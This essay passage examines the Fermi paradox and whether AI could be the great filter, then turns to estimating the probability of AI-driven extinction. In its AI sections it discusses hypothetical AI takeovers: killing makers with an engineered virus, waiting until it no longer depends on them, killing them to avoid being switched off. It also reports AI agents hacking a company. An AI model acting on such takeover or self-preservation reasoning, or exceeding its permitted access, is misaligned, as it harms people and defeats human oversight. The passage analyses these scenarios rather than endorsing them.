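Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar point in 2012. Xu does not endorse SIA, and the reply is mainly a test of consistency. People who accept Grace's conclusion because SIA favours it by enormous odds should also accept that they live in a simulation, because SIA favours that by even larger odds. If they find the simulation conclusion too strange to believe on such grounds, they have the same reason to doubt Grace's.

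### Rejecting SIA

Many people reject SIA for other reasons, including the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Without SIA, the early and late filters in our example stay equally likely, and our chance of expanding stays at 25%. The silence can still lower our estimate of q, but only by the amount that w ÷ (1 + w) implies.

However, rejecting SIA may not change what we should do. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* argues that most non-causal decision theories have the same practical implications as SIA. Under these theories, you consider what follows if everyone who reasons as you do makes the same choice. Suppose we can fund either a project that helps only if the filter is late or an equally good one that helps only if it is early. If the filter is late, a million species face the same decision, and the choice affects all of them. Someone who cares about all those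 species, not just humanity, should back the first project even if early and late filters are equally likely.

### A hard past promises nothing

If we are alone because p is small, that is no reason to think q is low, but it doesn't guarantee that q is high either. Suppose p is one in a trillion, so Np is 0.001. The probability that the galaxy has no other expanding civilisation is then at least 99.9%, whatever the value of q. Finding the galaxy empty would therefore barely change our estimate of q, which has to come from what we know about weapons, politics and technology.

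Even proof that life almost never starts could only cancel the pessimism that the silence caused. In the table for w, the probability that q is high rises towards the 50% we began with but never exceeds it. Bostrom would welcome finding that Mars is lifeless, but he says the filter may lie both behind us and ahead of us. Wilman and colleagues also allow for an early and a late filter of comparable difficulty.

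Hanson thinks that most of the filter is in our biological past. As an illustration, he divides it into eleven steps, each with about a 1% chance of success. One is getting the right kind of planet, nine are evolutionary, and the last is avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonisation. The chance of passing all eleven is 10⁻²², which is roughly low enough to leave the observable universe empty. We have passed ten of the steps, but on these figures we would have only about a 1% chance of passing the last.

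## Whether AI could explain the missing civilisations

A late filter has to stop nearly every species that reaches our stage, so Bostrom suspected a dangerous technology that almost all of them discover. Several writers have since proposed that artificial intelligence is that technology. But a machine able to destroy its makers might also be able to spread through the galaxy, and we see no machines doing that.

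### Garrett's race between AI and spaceflight

Garrett (2024), a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, sets out a detailed version of the proposal in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and that all of them develop AI early in their history and also try to settle other planets, which takes longer. AI is mostly a problem of computation, which AI itself can help to solve, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and fragile bodies. Garrett expects machines to surpass human intelligence perhaps within a few decades, and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet to take many decades or even centuries. Until such a settlement exists, a single disaster on the home planet can kill everyone.

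He describes two such disasters. Rival groups might hand their weapons over to AI, which decides so quickly that a small conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Or a superintelligent AI that no longer needs its makers might decide that they use too much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

Garrett thinks that settling several planets would make a civilisation much safer. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the mistake. People could also test dangerous systems on an isolated outpost. Spreading out seems a good defence against a war or a virus, but it is a weaker one against a hostile superintelligence, because Garrett also says that machines would be especially well suited to space travel, so they could follow the settlers.

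If AI nearly always wins the race, a civilisation sends out detectable signals for only about 100 to 200 years. Garrett puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. He takes the first three factors (new stars per year, the fraction with planets, and suitable planets per system) to multiply to about 0.1. For the three fractions that cover life, intelligence and technology he uses another 0.1. The number of civilisations sending out signals at any one time, which he calls N and we have called n, is then

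n ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L.

If L is between 100 and 200 years, the galaxy has one or two such civilisations at a time. Garrett argues that it is hardly surprising that radio telescopes, which cover only a small patch of sky at once, have not found another.

### How much work does the short lifetime do?

Garrett acknowledges that 0.1 is an optimistic value for the three biological and technological fractions together, and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the true value is one in a billion, then n is 10⁻¹⁰ × L. Even if each civilisation lasted a billion years, the galaxy would contain only 0.1 of them on average. We need a short lifetime to explain the silence only if we assume that civilisations arise often.

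Even with the optimistic value, we can learn little about L from radio silence. If civilisations lasted a million years, Garrett's formula would give 10,000 at a time, still too few for us to expect one within 500 light years.

The absence of settlers is more informative, but it makes the proposal harder to defend. Garrett's figures imply one new civilisation every hundred years, or about 50 million in the past 5 billion years. If we would have noticed any that spread through the galaxy, no more than about 3 in 50 million can have done so. Garrett's claim that "almost all" technical civilisations collapse is too weak to explain this. Even if AI destroyed 99.9% of them, 50,000 would survive, and many of those could have settled the galaxy long before humans evolved.

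A few survivors would also make the calculated n too low, because L is an average. If 999 out of 1,000 civilisations last 200 years and the other lasts 10 million, the average is about 10,200 years, and n is about 100.

According to heise online's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?*, Garrett has since argued that AI might speed up technology so much that a civilisation is detectable for only a few decades. The civilisation could outgrow the kinds of signal we know how to look for without dying out. This could explain why we detect no signals, but it doesn't explain why nobody has settled here.

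### Where are the machines?

An AI that replaces its makers removes one civilisation but leaves behind another potential settler, which needs no air or food and can wait out a long journey. If such AIs were common enough to explain the missing civilisations, we should also expect to see signs of the AIs.

While discussing the chance that some disaster lies ahead of us, Robin Hanson remarked in parentheses that it couldn't be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". Katja Grace argued the same in 2010, a few months after publishing her argument for doom from SIA. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter* (Lewis 2015) developed Hanson's remark further. If the filter lies ahead of us, many species have reached our stage and then disappeared from view. If hostile AI usually destroyed such species and then expanded, we should see it in the sky, or it should already have destroyed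 us. So the more confident we are that the filter is late, the less we should expect expanding AI to be the main danger, and vice versa.

Lewis did not conclude that AI is safe. He imagines that a planet has a one in a googol chance (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros) of producing intelligent life, which then has only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of AI. The sky would look as empty as it does now, and we would be in great danger. The version of his essay on the forum LessWrong is titled *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). In the discussion under it, one participant reported that people at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, had always taken this view, and that their worry came from arguments about AI rather than from the empty sky.

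The objection also applies to some people who think AI is the filter. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species and notes that the Neanderthals died out after they met ours. He expects almost any capable AI to seek resources and power, because these help with nearly every goal. He suggests that such an AI might now be moving through space and killing any species that reveals itself. But an AI that seeks resources has good reason to use the material of every system it reaches, whether or not anyone there is sending signals, and our solar system appears untouched. Bailey concedes that there is no astrobiological evidence for his proposal, but says that finding an alien AI with no trace of biological makers would support it. It would, but it would also show that AI can outlive its makers, which would make the absence of other machines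 more puzzling.

One reply is that we can't see the machines because they travel almost as fast as light. In the discussion of Lewis's essay, one participant calculates that machines crossing the galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive only about 100 years after the light from their departure. We would have almost no chance of living in the century between the two. This explains why we might not see an invasion coming, but not why nobody had invaded the galaxy before we evolved, so late in its history.

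### Machines that die with their makers

Defenders of the AI filter therefore have to explain why machines that destroyed the civilisation that built them wouldn't go on to spread through the galaxy. The simplest explanation is that the machines are destroyed too, as in the nuclear war Garrett describes.

Whether an AI that kills its makers could explain the missing civilisations depends on when it does so. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, defines a threshold that a civilisation crosses when its machines can mine, manufacture, repair themselves and launch probes away from their home planet with little help from living beings. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away. An AI that killed its makers before it could maintain its own power stations and chip factories would soon break down, but one that waited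 until after the threshold would have everything it needed to expand.

So AI could explain the missing civilisations if disasters nearly always came before that threshold. A war between automated armies might well come early. A deliberate takeover is less likely to come early, since a machine clever enough to defeat its makers should also realise that it still needs them and wait. Machines on some planets might misjudge this, but for takeovers to be the explanation, machines would have to misjudge it on almost all of them.

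Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, also arrives at an empty galaxy, but without any violence. Dougan expects intelligent species to die out because they stop having enough children. They have no predators, they keep their infants alive, they invent contraception, and prosperity gives them other things to do. If human fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman, Dougan's model projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, fall to about 10 million by the mid-2500s and drop below 10,000 shortly after 3000. In Dougan's account, machines take over a growing share of the work but remain tools, and they stop when the last person dies.

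Falling fertility could act as a filter only if it held for every group on millions of planets. Fertility differs a great deal between groups (Dougan's own table lists 4.5 children per woman in Nigeria and 1.0 in China), and over a thousand years any group that kept wanting large families would come to make up most of the population. Dougan replies that fertility is falling almost everywhere and that no advanced economy has reversed the decline. That is a serious point about the next century, but it doesn't establish the uniformity a filter would need.

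Dougan also argues that machines will not become conscious, because conscious machines would colonise the galaxy and we see none doing so. But machines could spread without being conscious, as bacteria do. And if we are the first species in the galaxy to build computers, no machines could have colonised it yet, so their absence is not evidence of what computers will become.

### Machines that stay at home

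Perhaps the machines outlive their makers but have no desire to expand. The forum post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who wrote in 2024 that evolution after humans won't involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". The post argues that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. It concludes that either AI destroys itself along with its makers, or humanity is the first species in the galaxy to get this far.

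The combination isn't impossible. An AI might kill its makers only because they could switch it off. In the discussion of Lewis's essay, somebody suggests a machine whose only goal is to keep its reward signal at the maximum, which it could do on one planet. Such a machine might still build a few outposts in case something happened to its star. Natural selection could also return as soon as any machine copied itself. If one machine in a thousand made copies that travelled and made more copies, the travellers would soon be the most numerous kind.

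Ivliev reports a gentler version that the astronomer Sergey Popov proposed in May 2026. In Popov's account, civilisations leave more of their large decisions to AI as they grow more complicated. People might want a galactic empire for prestige or romance, but a rational AI adviser would tell them it was a waste of effort. The galaxy would then be silent because living civilisations stay at home, rather than because AI has killed them.

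Ivliev's objection is that whether something is rational depends on what you want. Anyone who wants their knowledge or their descendants to survive has a reason to keep a backup near another star. He puts this as a comparison:

pV > c,

where p in this case is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys everything in one place, V is the value of what would be lost, and c is the cost of the backups. He argues that c is tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun receives in nine hours. A civilisation could send one probe to each of the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years by launching one a year for 10,000 years.

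V is the weak part of this calculation. A civilisation might care only about its own members, who gain nothing from an archive that survives them. But Popov's argument requires practically every civilisation to feel that way, and a single exception is enough for Ivliev's.

### Machines we would fail to notice

Some writers accept that the machines spread but deny that we would see them. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* uses simulations in which artificial intelligence usually becomes the main kind of intelligence in the galaxy. The paper suggests that it would ignore us because it would regard an unrelated biological species as neither a threat nor a resource, but describes this as speculative. Machines that ignored us could still destroy our habitat while pursuing their own projects. To be everywhere and leave no mark, they must also have little use for planets,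 asteroids or starlight.

Ivliev expects expansion to be quiet for practical reasons. Small probes that stay dormant most of the time are cheap and hard to attack, and a cautious civilisation would limit how often the probes copied themselves. The probes might carry archives, instruments and frozen embryos, and leave planets with life alone.

Ivliev thinks that even quiet probes should have reached the solar system by now if any old civilisation within reach had learned to build them, and that the lack of any known artefact suggests none did. He places the filter before the development of self-sustaining industry in space, a stage at which the dangers of AI are one obstacle among several. But hardly anyone has looked for such probes in the solar system, so not having found any is weak evidence that they are absent.

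### Putting numbers on the dispute

Garrett and Lewis look at the same silence and draw nearly opposite conclusions from it. A short formula shows where they part.

Let M be the expected number of other civilisations in the galaxy that reached our stage long enough ago for us to have noticed if they had expanded. AI ends a share *a* of them. After such an end, the chance of visible expansion (by the machines) is e₁. For the rest, whether they survive or die of something else, the chance is e₂. The expected number of visible expanders is M[a·e₁ + (1 − a)·e₂], and the probability of silence is

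exp(−M[a·e₁ + (1 − a)·e₂]).

The expression in square brackets is the q of earlier sections, split into civilisations that AI ends and civilisations that it doesn't.

Compare a galaxy in which AI ends 90% of civilisations with one in which it ends 10%. Let M be 4 and e₂ be 0.5:

| Chance that the machines expand visibly (e₁) | Probability of silence if AI ends 90% | Probability of silence if AI ends 10% | What silence favours |
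|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 17% | The 90% share, by 5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 14% | Neither |
| 1 | 2% | 11% | The 10% share, by 5 to 1 |

If machines that take over from their makers never expand, AI removes potential settlers, so an empty galaxy suggests that AI is deadly. If they always expand, AI guarantees settlement by civilisations that might otherwise have stayed at home, so an empty galaxy suggests that AI is usually harmless. If they expand exactly as often as other civilisations do, AI takeovers have no effect on how empty the galaxy looks.

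For these two shares, the odds that silence gives in favour of the higher one are

exp[0.8 × M × (e₂ − e₁)].

So the direction of the evidence depends only on whether e₁ is smaller or larger than e₂. Garrett's argument requires e₁ to be smaller and Lewis's requires it to be larger, but nobody has measured either number.

All three proposals from 2026 lower e₂. Popov's AI kills nobody, so it doesn't raise *a*. Dougan's civilisations die of low birth rates, so they also belong to the share that AI doesn't end. Quiet probes lower e₁ as well, since a hostile machine could use them as easily as a surviving civilisation could. If e₁ and e₂ are both zero, the sky is silent whatever AI does, so the silence is no evidence about *a*.

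The strength of the evidence depends on M. If M is 0.01, the probability of silence is above 99% in every case in the table, and the odds of 5 to 1 shrink to 1.004 to 1. A person who initially thought the two shares equally likely would move from 50% to 50.1% or 49.9%. Lewis's example with the googol is a case of this. If there were probably no other civilisations, there were probably none for AI to destroy, so the empty galaxy is almost no evidence of how often AI destroys them.

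The argument also fails if M is large. Suppose M is a million and the machines never expand. If AI ends 90% of civilisations, 100,000 escape it, and with e₂ at 0.5 about 50,000 of them should have expanded, which makes silence practically impossible. For even a 5% chance of silence, AI would have to end all but about six of the million. With the 50 million civilisations that Garrett's figures imply, a 5% chance of silence would require that no more than about one in 8 million escape, and that the machines stay hidden in all but about one case in 17 million.

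We don't know M, and silence is evidence about that too. Suppose M is equally likely to be 4 or 0.01, and AI is equally likely to end 90% or 10% of civilisations. If the machines never expand, the silence raises the probability that AI ends 90% of civilisations from 50% to 61%. If they always expand, the silence lowers it only to 48%. The second change is smaller because expanding machines would make silence unlikely at M = 4 whether AI ends 90% or 10% of civilisations. In that case, the silence mainly tells us that M is probably 0.01.

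If we replace the 4 with a million, both changes practically disappear. A galaxy with a million civilisations doesn't fit the silence whether AI ends 10% of them or 90%, so we conclude that M is 0.01 and learn almost nothing about AI. Silence is useful evidence about *a* only if we have other reasons to think that civilisations are common, or if we accept SIA, which gives far more weight to galaxies with many civilisations.

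### Two alarms in a greenhouse

If a late filter and expanding AI count against each other, as Lewis claims, we should possibly be more optimistic when we have convincing evidence for both dangers than when we have it for only one. Miller (2018) reaches this result in *When two existential risks are better than one*, using Bayesian models in which humanity is at risk from at most one of the two.

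Strong arguments for two dangers that can't both be real might mean that something is wrong with the way we assess such dangers. A greenhouse, for example, might have one alarm for heat and another for cold. If only the cold alarm sounds, the tomatoes are probably freezing, but if both sound at once, the wiring is probably faulty and the tomatoes may be fine.

This works only if the two arguments exclude each other. If machines often kill their makers and then stay at home or break down, e₁ is low, and AI could itself be the late filter. Both arguments would then be about the same danger. They could also fail for unrelated reasons, and then a flaw in one would be no reason to doubt the other.

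### Why should we be the first?

A different argument is that AI can't be very dangerous, because if it were, somebody else would have met the danger before us and we would see the results. This assumes that we are typical. Bousso (2015), in *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, states the principle that we are likely to be typical of any collection of intelligent beings, as long as we don't define the collection in a way that makes us special. For example, a randomly chosen human has a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of humans.

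*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another forum post, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It argues that if AI here could take over the Earth and keep growing, the same should have happened in countless other places, and astronomers should see stars that suddenly dim, brighten or disappear. They don't see this, so unless we are unique, something must stop the growth before it becomes visible from far away. According to the post, human energy use has already grown by about seven powers of ten and should hit some limit within the next five to seven powers of ten.

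But we are unlikely to be the first species to build AI only if many others build it too. If a thousand species in the galaxy ever build AI, a random one has a 0.1% chance of being the first. If only one ever does, it is certain to be the first. Evidence that nobody came before us therefore favours a galaxy with one such species over a galaxy with a thousand, by 1,000 to 1, and doesn't change how dangerous AI is likely to be. The physicists who set off the first nuclear explosion on Earth, in New Mexico in July 1945, could have wrongly concluded beforehand that their bomb would fail because they were unlikely to be the first.

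Dangerous AI could even make it *normal* to be first. Imagine a thousand galaxies, each of which would produce a hundred intelligent species one after another if nobody interfered. In every galaxy, the first species builds an AI that kills it and takes over all the habitable planets, so the other 99 never evolve. A thousand species exist in total, and every one of them was the first in its galaxy to face AI. If AI were harmless and everybody stayed at home, there would be 100,000 species, and only 1% of them would have been first. Somebody who trusts in typicality and learns that we are first should then favour the deadly galaxies over the peaceful ones by 100 to 1. (Galaxies where the first species survives AI and does the settling itself fit equally well, so this isn't evidence that AI is deadly.)

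People have also used typicality to argue that AI is dangerous. Bailey thinks we should treat the Earth as an average planet, and concludes that life can't be rare, that the filter probably lies ahead of us, and that AI is a good candidate for it. The forum post also treats the Earth as average, but finds no good reason to worry about a takeover by AI. Both assume that M is large, which the silence gives us reason to doubt. One critic objects that the post counts the absence of alien AI as evidence but ignores the equally complete absence of civilisations that survived AI.

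If we still assume that M is large, both e₁ and e₂ must be close to zero, unless practically every civilisation meets the same fate. The post explains this with a limit on growth that nobody gets past. But as another critic points out, a limit that applies to everyone also applies to machines, which could take over a planet, kill its inhabitants and then reach the limit. The post's author answers that an AI is unlikely to stop in the narrow range between conquering a planet and becoming visible from other stars. But on the post's own figures, that range is several powers of ten wide.

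## Whether AI-driven extinction has a base rate

We can learn little from an empty galaxy about how often AI destroys the civilisations that build it. An insurer can work out how often drivers crash by counting drivers and crashes. To do the same for AI, we would need to know how many civilisations had built AI more capable than themselves and how many of those had died out as a result.

### Nothing to count yet

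We can treat each of those civilisations as a trial. A trial ends when AI has killed everybody, or when the civilisation has lived alongside superior AI long enough that the danger has clearly passed. We know of no completed trials. Humanity's trial is still in progress, so we can't count it yet.

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to estimate a probability from a few trials. If an outcome has occurred k times in n trials, and every value of its probability seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that it occurs next time is

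(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has occurred k times in n trials has a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next one. A mechanic who opens ten gearboxes of a new model and finds three bad ones should put the chance that the next one is bad at 4/12, or one third. For extinction caused by AI, k and n are both zero, so the rule gives 1/2.

This 50% is only the average of the uniform prior that Laplace assumed. With no trials to change it, it comes out exactly as it went in. A more general version of the rule makes this easier to see. It adds *a* imaginary extinctions and *b* imaginary survivals to the real ones:

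(k + a) ÷ (n + a + b).

Laplace's rule sets both *a* and *b* to 1. Someone who instead starts with one imaginary extinction and 99 imaginary survivals has a prior with an average of 1%, and their estimate stays at 1%.

| Completed trials | Extinctions among them | Estimate from Laplace's prior | Estimate from the 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 0 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 5.5% |
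| 1,000 | 100 | 10.1% | 9.2% |

A thousand completed trials would bring the two people close to agreement, but we are in the top row.

Even the 50% depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. If we distinguish between extinction, survival under machine control, and survival with humans in charge, the natural extension of Laplace's rule gives each a probability of one third, which lowers the chance of extinction without any new evidence about AI.

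### Four years and 200,000 years

We can't infer that AI is safe from the fact that it hasn't killed us so far. Whether AI is harmless or nearly always deadly, anyone who asks if it will kill everybody belongs to a civilisation that it hasn't killed yet.

Humans existed before AI did, so the case for counting our survival as evidence is better than it was for the origin of life. But our survival is weak evidence even if we ignore the selection effect. Counting from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, we have survived for about four years. Even with an annual extinction risk of 44%, we would have had a one in ten chance of surviving that long.

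Most of the danger may also lie ahead, since AI can't kill us all until it can overpower us. Suppose the total risk is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, and in either case 2% of it falls before today. The chance of surviving until now is 99% if the risk is high and 99.98% if it is low, so our survival lowers the probability of the high risk only from 50% to 49.8%.

A long record of survival can tell us much more. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

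e^(−μt).

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the risk of humans going extinct from natural causes is almost certainly below about 1 in 14,000 per year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Our species would have had only a one in a million chance of surviving its roughly 200,000 years at the higher rate, and a one in ten chance at the lower. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year.

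They also checked whether this record is misleading because only survivors can examine it. If human species typically died out after 1,000 years but typically needed a million years to develop science, the few that developed it in time would have done so unusually fast, typically within about 1,000 years, and would look back on a short history. Our long history is therefore evidence against a high extinction rate, even after allowing for this selection effect. In the simplest version of their model, the correction raises the strictest limit by a factor of only about 1.2.

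The argument fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because every species that developed it would then have a long history, however high its risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall find such a fixed delay implausible. Signs of modern behaviour, such as advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the timing doesn't seem to have been fixed.

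But the three authors stress that the limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined since our species appeared. Our ancestors lived for 200,000 years without superior AI, so their survival does not count as a trial of that danger.

### Borrowing a rate from something else

When an insurer has no data on a new model of car, she can use data on similar cars. Several classes of past events resemble extinction by AI in some respect, and they give wildly different rates:

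| Reference class | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Mammal species, at a high estimate | 1 in 5,600 per century |
| Humans, from natural causes | Below 1 in 140 per century, probably below 1 in 870 |
| Ten earlier technologies that people feared | 1 in 12 for each new one, by Laplace's rule |
| Other kinds of human that lived alongside ours | 4 in 5 eventually, by Laplace's rule |

The figure for mammals comes from an estimate of 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall cite as a check on their own limit. Other estimates are far lower. Disease, a changing climate or a better competitor can wipe out any mammal, including humans. We should be harder to wipe out than most, because we live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. However, the danger in question is a competitor that we build ourselves, which no other mammal has done.

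The same class can also give a much more alarming figure, since more than 99% of all species that have ever existed are extinct. This figure covers every cause of extinction over hundreds of millions of years, so it does not mean that AI has a 99% chance of killing us.

The fate of our closest relatives looks more relevant, because they met a more capable species. Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia were all alive after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and all are now extinct. With three extinctions in three trials, Laplace's rule gives a 4/5 probability of extinction in the next case. Corrected for gaps in the fossil record, the typical lifespan of a hominin species was about 970,000 years. Our own lineage probably drove some of these species to extinction.

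But these three trials are hardly independent, since the competitor was the same each time. We also chose the class because its members had died out. Seven species of great ape have survived alongside us, although we have pushed them into small areas of forest. If we add them, there are three extinctions in ten trials, and the estimate falls from 4/5 to 1/3. The Neanderthals also didn't design us, so they couldn't test us beforehand or choose not to make us. On the other hand, our ancestors needed food and took many years to raise each child, whereas a program can copy itself in minutes.

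Nuclear weapons, like AI, are an invention that rival powers rush to develop because each fears falling behind. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall recall that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand killed everybody, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. This estimate rests on a president's impression and an assumed fraction, not on an observed frequency.

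We could instead count technologies. If people had feared that ten earlier inventions would end humanity, zero extinctions in ten trials would give a risk of 1/12 for the next one under Laplace's rule. If we count a thousand inventions of all kinds, the risk is about one in a thousand. No such list could include a human extinction, because nobody would be left to make it. Smaller disasters are better evidence, since a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to remember it. The absence of such a war is some evidence of how well governments control bombs, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a bomb doesn't make plans or resist being dismantled.

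### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. They grant that no event has a single correct class, so extinction by AI differs from other events only in degree. For car accidents, two reasonable classes might give risks that differ by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. But animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

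A forecaster without a reference class can sometimes rely on a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how impact frequency falls with size, and can calculate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and government.

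That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that judgements of this risk differ too much to be useful. Their main example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, debated the risks from June to October and were rewarded for accuracy. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero.

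A group's record on ordinary forecasts is very weak evidence of its skill with rare events, so a better record gives us little reason to trust one group over another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and then only slightly. To tell with confidence which one is better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

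Forecasters are easier to judge if we test them only on rare events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 10,000 independent events should expect about 100 of them to happen, and if none does, they have clearly overestimated the probabilities. But that would show only that they overestimate those kinds of events. Without a suitable reference class for AI-driven extinction, it is hard to judge the forecasters as well as the forecasts.

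Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates, especially when the restrictions are costly. They recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of measurable milestones, such as how much work AI can do.

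### Estimating without a reference class

In the discussion on AI Snake Oil, the blog that published the essay, Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies raise it. Englander accepts that policies should be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but asks why they shouldn't also have to be worthwhile if it is high.

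Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a government deciding what to do when it doesn't know the risk, but it gives us no reason to think the risk is low.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends using probabilities for unique events, including in policy. Whether a government restricts AI or leaves it alone, it is acting on a judgment about how large the risk is, and stating that judgment as a probability at least lets other people see it and dispute it.

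We can make the reasoning visible by breaking the event into steps, as the Drake equation does. People must build AI that could overpower us, it must have goals that conflict with ours, our attempts to control it must fail, and everyone must die as a result. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the total is about 6%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%. None of these numbers comes from a frequency, so we have replaced one guess with four, but the smaller guesses are easier to check. For example, we can test whether a method of control works, though we can't safely test whether humanity would survive its failure.

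Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives each step a wide range of values instead of a single best guess, as Sandberg and colleagues did for the factors of the Drake equation. His headline estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

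The average risk is the right figure for someone who wants to know how likely she is to die, though it can mislead someone who wants to know what a typical scenario looks like. If nine scenarios in ten have a risk of 0.1% and the tenth has a risk of 50%, the typical risk is 0.1%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5%. Sandberg and colleagues found that many draws gave an empty galaxy, which was the outcome they wanted to explain. With AI-driven extinction, a few very dangerous scenarios can account for nearly all the risk.

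Forecasters can also update on what AI systems do. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company this summer to solve a problem. Suppose such incidents are three times as likely if AI is going to destroy us as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, someone who began at 1% should move to about 3%, someone at 10% to 25%, and someone at 50% to 75%. The factor of three is invented for illustration. People who study the incident will disagree about the real factor, but unlike people arguing about whether we resemble Neanderthals, they can examine why the agents did it and how easily people stopped them.

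Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that AI-driven extinction has no base rate. Some estimates of its probability can still be better than others, because people can have better or worse evidence about how AI behaves and whether anyone can control it.

### What experts say now

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

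*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the previous survey, in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median then doubled to 10%, while the mean barely rose. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median that far.

The question sets no deadline and includes futures in which people are alive but have permanently lost control, so the answers don't show how many respondents expect everyone to die. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 survey partly because of how it framed the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 2023 survey used four variations of the question, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. It adds that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so the results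 don't merely reflect worried researchers being more likely to finish.

The results also leave out people who never started the survey. AI Impacts sent its latest invitations to 19,874 addresses and received responses from about 10% of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because AI Impacts took the addresses from journals and conferences in which those researchers now publish less.

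*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that an AI Impacts survey described AI able to do all human work in two ways, and experts' median dates for its arrival differed by more than 69 years. If wording changes experts' answers about timing that much, we shouldn't expect their answers about extinction to be precise.

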